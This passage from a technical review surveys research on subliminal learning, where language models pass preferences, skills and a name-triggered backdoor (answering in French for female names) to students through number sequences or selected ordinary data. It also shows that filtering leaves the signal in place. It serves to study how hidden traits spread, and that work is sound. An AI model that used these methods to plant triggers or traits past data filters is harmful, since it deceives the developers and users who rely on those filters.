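The derivation assumes that the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs, such as its logits or probabilities, but a student in the number-sequence experiment sees only sampled tokens. By the expectation identity, the student's average first step on tokens sampled at temperature 1 is the same as it would be with the teacher's full probabilities, so it can't point away from the teacher either. This is an inference from the derivation and the identity, and it holds only on average.

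In the two-weight example, a training step on one sampled number raises *a* in 52.5% of cases and lowers it, which is the wrong direction, in the other 47.5%. A step on a batch of 1,600 numbers, half from each request, raises *a* about 98% of the time.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the extension in real language models. The researchers made teacher models prefer an animal by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations, then trained students to recover that vector from number sequences. With many samples, training on sampled tokens initially moved students in nearly the same direction as training on full distributions, in both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

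But that direction was not close to the teacher's vector. Some changes to a model affect its number sequences strongly and others weakly, and the first step favors the changes with strong effects. In the two-weight example, likewise, a student that sees only request 1 moves *b* ten times as far as *a* in its first step. Further steps can correct this, but if the student trains repeatedly on the same samples, the random errors in them repeat too and don't average out.

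Filtering complicates the inference, because filtered text would change even the student of an unbiased teacher. The relevant comparison is with a control student trained on the unbiased teacher's filtered text. Suppose the biased teacher's weights differ from the original by a small Δ, and let r(y) = ln[B(y)/U(y)] for each response y. To a first approximation, the difference between the two students' average first steps, multiplied by Δ, is proportional to

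Var[r(y)], taken over the surviving responses to each request and averaged over requests.

This is also an inference, combining the filter formula with the theorem. The variance can't be negative, so on average the biased teacher's student moves further in the teacher's direction than the control does, unless all surviving responses to a request have the same ratio B(y)/U(y), in which case the filter has removed all evidence of which teacher wrote them. For small changes, the variance is about twice the KL divergence between the two filtered teachers, so the difference that would let an observer tell the teachers apart also determines how strongly the text pulls the student toward the biased one.

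## What carries a trait through sampled text

A biased teacher's text differs statistically from an unbiased teacher's, but this difference alone doesn't show which feature of the text changes the student. Researchers have proposed several carriers: particular numbers, rare positions where the trait changes the teacher's choice, the overall frequencies of numbers, and a direction in the teacher's internal activations. Madl argues that these accounts are compatible because different carriers operate in different experimental setups.

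### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. A language model computes the logit of token i by multiplying its final internal vector, h, by an output vector wᵢ for that token. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the vectors have only thousands of entries, so the output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Suppose a love of owls adds c times the output vector of "owl" to h. The logit of every token i then changes by

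c (wᵢ · w_owl).

When a model becomes more likely to say "owl", it also becomes more likely to write numbers whose output vectors point partly in the same direction as the vector for "owl". Zur and colleagues call these numbers entangled with "owl". They expect the effect to work in reverse too, so a student that learns to write these numbers more often should also become more likely to say "owl".

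To find entangled numbers, they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved owls, asked for its favorite animal, and looked for the number tokens with the highest probability. One of them was 087. When they instead told the model to love the number 087, "owl", which had had a probability of 1%, became one of the five most likely answers. Telling it to love 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals. In Cloud and colleagues' datasets, for most animals, the teacher that loved the animal wrote its entangled numbers more often than other teachers did.

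Each entangled number is rare, so the effect of these numbers is visible only in a large sample. Zur and colleagues estimate that a typical dataset contains about 30,000 number tokens.

Even tiny overlaps between tokens' output vectors may be enough to carry a trait through sampled numbers. One objection in the comments on the version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* on LessWrong, an online forum, was that the overlaps should be tiny, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. With random output vectors of equal length and 3,600 dimensions, the typical overlap is one-sixtieth of a vector's squared length. If the logit of "owl" rose by 3, a typical number's logit would rise or fall by 0.05, changing its probability by about 5%. That change would be too small to detect for any single number in 30,000 tokens. Across all the numbers, though, the difference from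 an unbiased teacher would be about 0.00125 nats per token, or 37 nats in total, which is plenty to tell the two teachers apart.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the prompting experiments are not evidence that the two output vectors overlap. They show that a number in the prompt can affect a later answer, but Zur and colleagues did not report measuring the overlap.

When GPT-4.1 nano sampled only tokens with a probability above 5%, which excluded rare ones, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. Rare tokens therefore contribute to the transfer but do not account for all of it. Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues later excluded entangled tokens from the training data and still found transfer, so those tokens are not necessary for it. Blank and colleagues add that a student that has learned to prefer cats never names the cat as its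 least favorite animal, as it sometimes would if it had only learned to say "cat" more often.

### Greedy output and divergence tokens

Zur and colleagues also suggested a more general explanation, which they call statistical leakage. Each random draw reveals a little about the teacher's logits, and 30,000 draws reveal enough to transmit the preference. If the random draws are essential, text from a greedy teacher should not transmit the trait.

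Later papers report that greedy text can transmit a trait. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe write that Schrodi and colleagues found that traits transfer without leakage through random sampling. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the teacher's temperature. A preference for cats transferred best with greedy output, while a preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures.

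Greedy text can carry a trait because the trait sometimes changes which token is most probable. Suppose an unbiased teacher, at some position, gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.51 and the digit 6 a probability of 0.49, and a love of cats swaps these probabilities. Random sampling then produces 6 only two percentage points more often, while greedy decoding produces 6 instead of 4 every time. An observer who knew both teachers' probabilities could tell from that one greedy token which teacher produced it, whereas a randomly sampled token would provide only 0.0008 nats of evidence on average.

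Greedy decoding can also hide a trait's effect. If the trait changes the probabilities of 4 and 6 from (0.70, 0.30) to (0.65, 0.35), a greedy teacher still writes 4, while a sampling teacher writes 6 more often. Nief and colleagues suspect this explains their temperature results: greedy output works best when the teacher assigns high probability to the digit the trait favors, and sampling works better when the teacher spreads probability over several digits.

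Schrodi and colleagues use the term "divergence tokens" for the positions where the trait changes the teacher's choice of token. Blank and colleagues define them as positions where teachers with different biases would predict different tokens, while Nief and colleagues compare the biased teacher with the default model. Both papers describe divergence tokens as rare. Hadley and Gultepe report that these tokens account for a disproportionate share of what the student learns, and Nief and colleagues report that leaving them out of the training loss stops the trait from transferring.

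The remaining tokens still carry some information, since the two teachers' probabilities can differ even where their top choices agree. If leaving out the divergence tokens eliminates the effect, students evidently make little use of these smaller differences, although an observer with both sets of probabilities could use them.

Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the text, but not how a changed digit leads to a changed favorite animal. They also show that greedy output can carry information about the trait. Greedy text shows only the teacher's most likely token at any one prefix, but across 10,000 prompts it shows which way many near-ties fall, and the trait influences some of them.

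### Number frequencies

The frequency of each number could also carry a trait, regardless of the order in which the numbers appear. Tang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with small Pythia models they had fine-tuned to prefer an animal. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's 10,000 responses. They then replaced every number in the original, unbiased model's responses with an independent random draw from the teacher's counts. The new sequences kept the teacher's number frequencies, but no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it.

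To measure how much of the transfer survived, they compared three students of the same model, trained on the teacher's own sequences, the synthetic sequences and the unbiased model's sequences:

retained share = (p_synthetic − p_control) / (p_teacher − p_control),

where p is the probability that the student names the animal. For dogs in Pythia-160M, these probabilities were 0.459 for the synthetic sequences, 0.730 for the teacher's and 0.011 for the control, so the synthetic sequences retained 62% of the transfer. The table gives the results for three versions of the model. The second version read its pretraining data in a different order, and the third also started from different random weights.

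| Preference | Pythia-160M | Different data order | Different weights and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 62% | 92% | 46% |
| Cat | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| Lion | 52% | 40% | 72% |
| Pig | 69% | 91% | 47% |

The transfer depended on which numbers were likely. Tang and colleagues shuffled the probabilities among numbers with the same number of digits, which kept the distribution's shape but made different numbers likely. In five of six tests, the transfer then fell almost to the level of the control.

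In four OLMo models with a billion parameters, synthetic sequences retained only 5% to 36% of a preference for elephants. Frequencies therefore account for much of the signal in some models and little of it in others.

These results seem to conflict with earlier shuffling tests. Cloud and colleagues rearranged GPT-4.1 nano's numbers across responses, which keeps their frequencies but destroys their order and their connection to the prompt. Cloud confirmed to a LessWrong commenter that the shuffle moved whole numbers, not individual digits. Transfer fell drastically, and the team concluded that sequence-level effects mattered more than specific numbers. According to Tang and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Gemma models.

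Tang and colleagues' teachers wrote very little, which may explain part of the conflict. To teach a preference, the researchers trained each teacher to complete a sentence with an animal's name and then stop, and the teachers also learned to stop early when writing numbers. For dogs in Pythia-160M, the five teachers in the table averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per response, so there was almost no sequence to destroy. The synthetic responses contained about ten numbers, which gave the student many more draws from the teacher's distribution. When Tang and colleagues cut the synthetic responses to a single number, the retained share fell from 62% to 29%. For twelve other teachers, which wrote longer responses, even the full synthetic sequences retained 11%.

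Short responses can't be the whole explanation, because the strongest OLMo teachers also wrote mostly one number and the frequencies retained little of the trait. When a response contains only one number, resampling mainly destroys that number's relation to the prompt, so this relation probably carried much of the trait. An experiment with Pythia-160M supports this. The prompts contained 10 to 20 random example numbers, and removing them from the student's copy of the prompts roughly halved the transfer. The examples contained no trace of the trait, but the student learned more from the teacher's numbers when it saw the same examples the teacher had seen.

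The importance of frequencies also changed during the teacher's pretraining. For the dog trait in Pythia-160M, synthetic sequences produced about as much transfer as the teacher's own after 115,000 and 125,000 of the 143,000 training steps, but 62% as much at the end. When Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different stages of pretraining, this percentage depended mainly on the teacher's stage.

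The earlier tests used larger, instruction-tuned models, so the results do not directly contradict each other. For the models that most subliminal learning studies use, the shuffling tests still indicate that the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt matters most.

### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues looked inside the models for what carries the trait. As a language model processes text, each layer adds its results to a list of numbers at every position, called the residual stream. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to this stream to change the model's behavior, for example to make it talk about cats.

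Blank and colleagues extracted one vector for the teacher and another for the student. If h is the residual stream at the start of the model's reply to a request x, then

v_teacher = average over x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)],

v_student = average over x of [h_trained(neutral prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x)].

The teacher's vector represents the average change caused by the instruction "You love cats", and the student's vector represents the change caused by training on numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it, the student's vector aligned more closely with the teacher's as training progressed. For a control student trained on an unbiased model's numbers, the cosine similarity with the teacher's vector stayed at about 0.1.

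Similar directions could still be a side effect of learning the trait, so Blank and colleagues also intervened on each vector.

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher's vector while the prompted teacher writes numbers | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
| Add the teacher's vector to a model without the trait prompt while it writes numbers | Students acquire the trait at well above the original model's rate |
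| Add the student's vector to the original model while it answers questions | The model expresses the trait much more often |
| Undo the trained student's change along its vector | The trait weakens by more than half |

To undo the change, they replaced only the part of the student's activation along the vector with the corresponding part from the original model. For example, in two dimensions, if the vector points along the first axis, a student activation of (5, 2) and an original activation of (1, 3) give (1, 2). Setting the first number to zero instead could have produced an activation that never normally occurs in the model.

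These experiments suggest how meaningless text can transmit a trait. Like the weight *a* in the two-weight example, a vector for loving cats affects both what the model says about animals and, in ways specific to that model, which numbers it writes. A student that learns the vector to match the teacher's numbers also acquires the preference. In a separate experiment, students learned even random vectors from the text of teachers steered with them.

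The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues steered Qwen toward each of 16 animals and compared the results with how well the preference for each animal transferred through numbers. The rank correlation was 0.75. Preferences for the four animals where steering had no effect did not transfer.

Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.80 among 102 Pythia-160M teachers fine-tuned to love dogs, but the teacher's preference for dogs predicted transfer better, at 0.86. Once they accounted for that preference, steering added almost nothing to the prediction. They compared different teachers of one trait, whereas Blank and colleagues compared different traits, so steering could still help predict which traits transfer.

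Hadley and Gultepe present more direct evidence against a general steering-vector account. Using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they gave some teachers a preference with a system prompt and others with a steering vector, then compared their students. Both groups of students acquired the preference. Students of steered teachers reproduced the vector, most strongly at the layer where the researchers had added it, while students of prompted teachers showed only a slight resemblance to it. The researchers then froze the model and trained a single vector on the numbers the teachers had generated. This gave even stronger transfer than ordinary fine-tuning when the numbers came from steered teachers, but no reliable transfer when they came from prompted teachers.

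Hadley and Gultepe derived their reference vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the trait prompt itself. A prompted student might therefore follow Blank and colleagues' vector without resembling Hadley and Gultepe's. This difference cannot explain why training a free vector failed, since that vector could have pointed in any direction. It may have failed because Hadley and Gultepe placed it at a single layer, whereas a system prompt changes every layer.

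Interventions by Blank and colleagues show that a single direction accounts for much of the effect in their models, though they do not claim that it explains everything. In Qwen, adding the student's vector did not fully reproduce the trained student's preference for cats, and removing it did not fully eliminate the preference.

Another experiment by Hadley and Gultepe supports the idea that the connection between animals and numbers is arbitrary. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should have weakened it if the connection depended on learned associations, such as cats and their nine lives. They caution that the result shows transfer is sensitive to noise but doesn't prove that noise-like structure causes transfer in ordinary models.

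### Selecting data that already exists

A dataset can transmit a trait even if no biased teacher wrote any of it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed this by selecting examples from ordinary data. Syla and Li (2026) set out the theory in notes on a lecture by Shetty, one of the researchers. It builds on the low-rank structure that Golowich, Liu and Shetty had found in language models' logits. The assumption is that the log-probability of a response r to a request p under a system prompt s is approximately a product of two vectors:

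ln P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r).

The vector φ depends only on the system prompt, and ψ only on the request and response. Let v = φ(s) − φ(∅) be the difference between prompting the model to love owls and giving it no system prompt. Then

ln P(r | s, p) − ln P(r | p) ≈ v · ψ(p, r).

When an owl-loving teacher generates the responses, the left side is positive on average, because its average is the KL divergence between the prompted and unprompted models, though it can be negative for individual responses. The theory also assumes that fine-tuning mainly changes φ(∅), the model's default state. Training on many responses moves this state toward the sum of their ψ vectors, and so partly in the direction of v. The student then behaves somewhat as if it had the system prompt, although each example contributes very little.

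Nothing in this argument requires the teacher to write the text. Aden-Ali and colleagues started from a preference dataset, in which each request comes with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. They scored each example by how much the owl prompt increases the model's preference for r⁺:

[ln P(r⁺ | s, p) − ln P(r⁻ | s, p)] − [ln P(r⁺ | p) − ln P(r⁻ | p)].

Suppose the log-probabilities of the two responses are −40 and −42 without the prompt, and −41 and −43.5 with it. The prompt makes both responses less likely, but the gap between them grows from 2 to 2.5, so the score is 0.5. Aden-Ali and colleagues removed examples directly related to the trait, kept the highest-scoring of the rest, and trained a student on them without a system prompt. They used the method for animal preferences, a harmful persona, and answering in another language after training only on English text.

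In these experiments, the choice of examples carries the trait. A filter whose rule depends on the trait can add it to unrelated text, unlike a filter that treats two teachers' text alike.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) applies a similar idea to teacher-written numbers. It repeatedly replaces some of the training examples with ones that the trait prompt makes more probable under the current student. This produced a stronger preference than random replacement in all six combinations of model and trait.

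The theory also assumes that ψ is roughly the same in different models, which would let a trait pass between them. Tang and colleagues cite Aden-Ali and colleagues' work as one of two demonstrations that preferences can pass between model families through filtered ordinary text. The assumption fits number sequences less well, since *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* reports much weaker transfer between different models than within the same model.

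### Low-rank training and optimizers

Most of these studies trained students with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α scales it. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning. In their experiments, transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased, and it disappeared when all the weights were trainable. Qwen's preference for wolves was 8.9% before training, 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. They suggest that at intermediate ranks, the student matches the teacher's digits through a change that also affects its preferences, even though it could have simply memorized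 the digits' distribution.

The effect also depended on the prompt. Students trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt chose wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt, but 19.9% of the time when the prompt called the model ChatGPT. Activating the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles. A test with a different prompt could therefore miss a trait the student has acquired.

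Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights. They also concluded that students need an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales each weight's updates according to the size of its recent gradients. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), students predicted the numbers about equally well but did not acquire the trait. Blank and colleagues traced this failure to a small share of LoRA weights whose very large gradients dominate SGD's updates and mask the weak signal in the direction of the teacher's vector.

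In a follow-up experiment, the researchers froze the tenth of the LoRA weights with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same fixed scale. The trait still transferred, which suggests that the scaling need not be adaptive. The obstacle for SGD was apparently a few badly scaled weights.

Tang and colleagues then tested both requirements in Pythia-160M, using numbers from teachers that preferred dogs or lions. They tried a range of learning rates for each combination of method and optimizer.

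| Weights trained | AdamW, a version of Adam | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA correction only | Transfer | Transfer at least as strong |
| All weights | No transfer at any of eight learning rates | Transfer, but weaker than with LoRA |

With LoRA, the best learning rate for SGD was several hundred times higher than for AdamW, so an experiment that used similar rates for both could easily show no transfer with SGD. Tang and colleagues note that Nief and colleagues also obtained transfer with SGD at a suitable learning rate. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce another group's positive result with SGD.

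Trait transfer therefore requires neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer. This agrees with the shared-initialization theorem, which concerns ordinary gradient steps on all of a model's weights. Tang and colleagues also cite experiments in which training all the weights failed to transfer the trait with 10,000 examples but succeeded with far more, so some negative results may reflect too little data.

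The students that acquired the trait also became worse at predicting ordinary text, by roughly 1 to 4 nats per token, which is a serious loss of ability. Among students that remain useful after training on about 10,000 examples, researchers have still found the effect most reliably with LoRA.

### Students with different starting weights

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of this kind between models that began from different random weights. This may be because the connection between owls and numbers is arbitrary and differs from model to model, as Hadley and Gultepe suggest. Blank and colleagues tested part of this idea with Qwen and OLMo. A model's own steering vector helped it predict numbers it had generated under the same trait, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

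Tang and colleagues ran a much larger test, training thousands of students with different settings. They counted the students that had a higher probability of naming the target animal than every control student. For those students, the table also gives the percentage-point gain over a matched control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
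| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
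| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia with 160 million and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row contains far more successful students than expected by chance. For Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas more than 586 would do so by chance only 5% of the time. Transfer through numbers therefore doesn't require shared starting weights.

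Shared starting weights helped in Pythia, where models with the same starting weights but a different data order transferred preferences much better than models with the same data order but different starting weights. In OLMo, sharing the pretraining data helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights. In both families, transfer was by far the strongest when the teacher and student were exactly the same model. Most students whose teacher was a different model showed no clear effect, and the medians leave those students out, so the typical gain was even smaller than the table suggests. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, while training did little such damage in OLMo.

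To test the role of starting weights, Tang and colleagues had to train two new models from scratch. Pythia's developers had already released several models that supposedly differed only in their starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found that after the first training step, these models' weights were identical to the original Pythia-160M's. Any study that used them to test transfer between different starting weights would have compared models with the same starting weights.

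They also found that a model can be a good teacher and a poor student. They paired teachers and students from 13 stages of Pythia-160M's pretraining, and did the same for other versions of the model. The product of a teacher score and a student score, corrected for how close the two stages were, explained 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. For example, numbers from a teacher at 85,000 steps had a stronger effect on students from later stages than on a student from the teacher's own stage. The model that produced the text could barely learn from the signal in it, so if one student doesn't pick up a trait, the text may still carry it.

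## Traits taught by sampled tokens and by probabilities compared

If a student doesn't acquire a trait from its teacher's text, either the text doesn't reflect the trait or the student can't learn it from samples. Training a second student on the teacher's probabilities for the same text helps distinguish these explanations. If the two students have the same target on average and only the second acquires the trait, then the text did reflect the trait, and noise kept the first student from learning it. Dubiński and colleagues trained such a pair in October 2026, in experiments on traits more complex than a favorite animal.

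### A skill the student lacked

The teacher's skill is predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which no model could have learned in pretraining. The network has 420 parameters and turns four integers between −50 and 50 into four others. Given −4, −16, −3 and 25, for example, it returns 5, 6, −3 and 3. The teacher is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, fine-tuned on 50,000 such examples.

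The teacher then continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 general instructions. A filter removed prompts and responses that contained digits or words from the task's instructions. Two copies of the original model trained on the remaining text with identical settings. One learned from the sampled tokens, and the other from the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, excluding any that the filter would have rejected.

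The table shows how well each model predicted the network's outputs for 3,000 new inputs. "Variance explained" is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for always predicting the average output.

| Source of the answers | Variance explained | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92% | 1.05 |
| Student trained on probabilities | 38% | 3.73 |
| Student trained on sampled tokens | 0% | 5.88 |
| Best linear formula | 27% | 4.48 |
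| Always the average output | 0% | 5.46 |

The sampled-token student learned nothing measurable about the function, but it did learn the answer format. All its answers were four integers separated by commas, while the original model used that format for only 3 of the 3,000 inputs. The student learned the format from training text that contained no digits.

The other student explained more of the variance than a linear formula can, so it had learned some of the network's nonlinear behavior. However, this was the best result among the three random networks tested. For the other two, students trained on probabilities explained 21% and 25% of the variance, slightly less than the linear formulas did. Both still did clearly better than always predicting the average output, so all three students learned some of the function.

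Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether simpler interventions could produce the skill. A system prompt with 128 worked examples gave an average error of 5.59, worse than always giving the average output. A steering vector trained directly on the task explained 39% of the variance, about as much as the student. But the student had learned something more general. When the researchers added 0.5 to every input, the student still explained 29% of the variance, while the vector explained only 11%.

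### A skill the student already had

Sampled tokens alone improved letter counting, which the original model could already do to some extent. A student trained on them rose from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy, while the control scored 26.6%. The student's teacher scored 97.6%.

Transfer was stronger when Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention layers of both teacher and student. These layers combine information from different positions in the text. The student reached 59.8% accuracy, although its teacher was slightly less accurate than the first one, at 95.2%. The student also got 11.1% of questions right when the count was between 11 and 15, beyond the range the teacher had trained on, compared with 0.1% for the original model.

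The best system prompt raised accuracy to only 29.8%, and the best steering vector raised it to 48.8%. With the vector, the model got none of the higher counts right.

The letter-counting skill did not pass to a different model. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. Dubiński and colleagues take this as further evidence that subliminal learning requires a shared base model. Another possible reason is that Nemotron, unlike Qwen, started with almost no letter-counting skill for the samples to strengthen. Its score before training was close to the 9.1% expected from guessing, since the test had equal numbers of questions for each count from 0 to 10.

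The letter-counting experiment shows that a student can learn a useful amount of skill from a teacher's sampled tokens. No student in the experiment trained on the teacher's probabilities, so it doesn't measure how much skill is lost by using samples instead.

### A rule about when to answer in French

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned three teachers from Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when a prompt included a female name and in English otherwise. On average, the teachers answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with female names used in training, and never for prompts with male names or no name.

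The teachers then wrote number sequences, which contain neither names nor French. Three students trained on the teachers' probabilities for about 90,000 sequences answered in French for 23.5% of the prompts with those female names, with individual students ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%. They also did so for 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teachers had not trained on. They never did so for prompts with male names or no name, so they had learned the condition as well as the behavior.

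A student trained on 4.5 million sequences of sampled tokens also learned the rule. It reached 17.0% at its best checkpoint and fell to 8.5% by the end. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million sequences.

The larger dataset had 50 times as many sequences, but the runs also differed in several other ways, so the comparison does not show that a teacher's probabilities are worth 50 samples.

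| | Training on probabilities | Training on sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| How the teacher got the rule | Fine-tuning of its attention layers | Steering vector added at one layer |
| Student's trainable weights | Rank-8 LoRA, attention layers only | Rank-1 LoRA, attention and other layers |
| Sequences per update | 32 | 128 |
| Number of students | 3 | 1 |

Whether a trait transfers can depend on the choice of trainable weights alone. When Dubiński and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA on all layers of both teacher and student, at most 1.0% of answers were in French. With rank-1 LoRA on the same layers, the rate was 3.5%.

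The number of distinct sequences also overstates the difference in training. The students with access to probabilities went through their data 16 times, so they processed 1.44 million sequences in 45,000 updates. By its first French answer, the sampled-token student had processed 2.4 times as many sequences, but in only about 27,000 updates. It may also have begun to learn the rule much earlier, since in some other sampled-token runs the student's probabilities shifted toward French without any French answers appearing.

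Dubiński and colleagues selected the 90,000 sequences in two steps. They first removed answers that the original model would have written identically. They then scored each remaining answer by subtracting its log-probability under the original model from its log-probability under the teacher, and kept the half with the highest scores. A sequence with log-probabilities of −20 under the teacher and −21 under the original model would score 1, while one with −18 and −17.5 would score −0.5 and probably be discarded.

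Unlike an ordinary filter, this selection favors sequences typical of the teacher. It did not change the probabilities the students had to match at a given prefix, but it concentrated their training on sequences where the teacher and the original model differed most. The description of the 4.5 million sequences mentions no such selection. A fair comparison of how much data the two methods need would require a student trained on the sampled tokens of the same 90,000 sequences, with the same teacher and trainable weights.

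### Why the cost of sampling depends on the trait

Chen and colleagues compared training on probabilities with training on sampled tokens in an experiment on recovering a teacher's vector, using the same number sequences, optimizer and learning rate for both. Students trained on probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while those trained on sampled tokens fell well short even with tens of thousands.

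To explain the gap, Chen and colleagues split the vector into components. For a component of size δ, let λ measure how strongly it affects the probabilities of the numbers. After k updates at learning rate η on N sampled tokens, the expected squared error in that component is approximately

(1 − ηλ)²ᵏ δ² + [1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ]² / (Nλ).

The first term is what the student has not learned yet, and it shrinks with training. The second is sampling noise, which grows toward 1/(Nλ). A student trained on probabilities has only the first term.

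Suppose N is 10,000 and two components both have a size of 0.1, so δ² is 0.01. If λ is 1 for the first component, its noise approaches 0.0001, or 1% of δ². If λ is 0.01 for the second, its noise approaches 0.01, which equals δ². The student would need 100 times as many tokens to learn the second component as precisely as the first. The number of samples needed to replace the teacher's probabilities therefore depends on how strongly a trait affects the text.

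In the experiments, a student trained on 500 sampled sequences had its lowest error after 100 updates. By 1,000 updates its error had risen to 2.76, on a scale where a student that has learned nothing has an error of 1, so it was further from the teacher's vector than before training. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the same 500 sequences kept improving. With 8,000 sampled sequences, the lowest error came after 880 updates.

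More responses to the same 500 prompts helped about as much as responses to new prompts. Those prompts must already have covered what the student needed, so the additional samples mainly reduced noise. Chen and colleagues' students learned a single vector, and they caution that fine-tuning a model's weights may give different results.

### Animal preferences in the teacher's probabilities

Tang and colleagues studied soft distillation with simpler traits. Their teacher was a small Pythia model fine-tuned on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing how much people love bears. They used on-policy distillation. The student continued the first 64 tokens of an ordinary document with up to 128 of its own, and was trained to match the teacher's full distributions on them using reverse KL. Control students learned from a placebo teacher, fine-tuned on similar documents without animals.

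After 5,024 texts, every student gave its teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than its control did. The median gain was between 9 and 31 percentage points, depending on the animal, and it peaked at 16 to 43 points after 20,000 to 60,000 texts. When the training texts were existing documents, reusing a few hundred of them many times gave about 90% of the transfer from 20,000.

Transfer was also more consistent than with number sequences. Every student showed a gain over its control, even when the teacher had different starting weights or pretraining data, and sharing the teacher's base model gave no consistent advantage. In a test with more models, the preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. With number sequences, most students whose base model differed from the teacher's had shown no clear effect, although Tang and colleagues held those students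 to a stricter standard, requiring each to beat every control.

Some students learned little even from full probabilities. A teacher built from Pythia after 2,000 steps of pretraining could pass its preference to students from much later stages. But teachers from those later stages, whose own preference was stronger, taught a student from step 2,000 almost nothing. Since that student had the teacher's full probabilities, the limit was its own ability to learn from them.

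### Fewer tokens, stronger transfer

A student can learn a preference for bears directly from the probability the teacher gives to the word "bear". To find out how much of the transfer happened this way, Tang and colleagues used forward KL to train students on only the teacher's K most probable tokens at each position.

Shorter lists often increased the transfer, which peaked when the list length, K, was between 5 and 30, out of a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. At K = 1, the students became so much worse at predicting ordinary text that the researchers excluded them.

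The bias of top-K lists may explain the peak. A student trained on such a list learns to give each listed token more probability than the teacher does. If the top ten tokens have a total probability of 0.60 and "bear" has 0.03, the student's target for "bear" is 0.03/0.60, or 0.05, instead of 0.03 as in the full distribution. Fine-tuning also made words related to the teacher's favorite animal appear in its top ten more than a hundred times as often as in the original model's.

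Tang and colleagues then removed from the loss 43 tokens that name ten animals, including plurals and capitalized forms. At K = 10, transfer fell sharply but did not disappear when the student was the same model as the teacher. When a Pythia model with 160 million parameters taught one with 410 million, almost none of the transfer remained. Removing the names of trees or colors similarly reduced the transfer of those preferences, except that a weak preference for pine mostly survived.

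Most of the transfer in these experiments therefore depended on the animals' names. The rest may have come from changes in unrelated tokens, as with number sequences. But related words such as "cub" stayed in the loss, so some of the rest may still have come directly from those words.

A further experiment fits this explanation. When all mentions of bears came in the first quarter of the synthetic documents, the teacher developed about as strong a preference for bears as when the mentions came in the last quarter, but its students acquired much less of it. The loss covered only text after the first 64 tokens. A teacher that had learned to predict mentions of bears near the beginning of a document may have given the word little probability in the text that the loss covered.

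### Filtering text and filtering probabilities

Tang and colleagues used prompts that named no animal on their list, and at each training step they discarded any continuation that named an animal or used a related word. This removed about a quarter of the students' continuations and 4% of the controls'. Another language model then found possible references to the target animal in 0.29% of the students' remaining continuations and 0.09% of the controls'. Although the word "bear" had almost disappeared from the text, it was still present in the probabilities.

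For example, suppose a teacher continues "She bought her son a toy" with *car* 40% of the time, *train* 30% and *bear* 30%, and a filter rejects any text that contains *bear*. If the other two continuations are equally likely to pass, the student's average target for the next word depends on whether it trains on the teacher's sampled tokens or its full probabilities.

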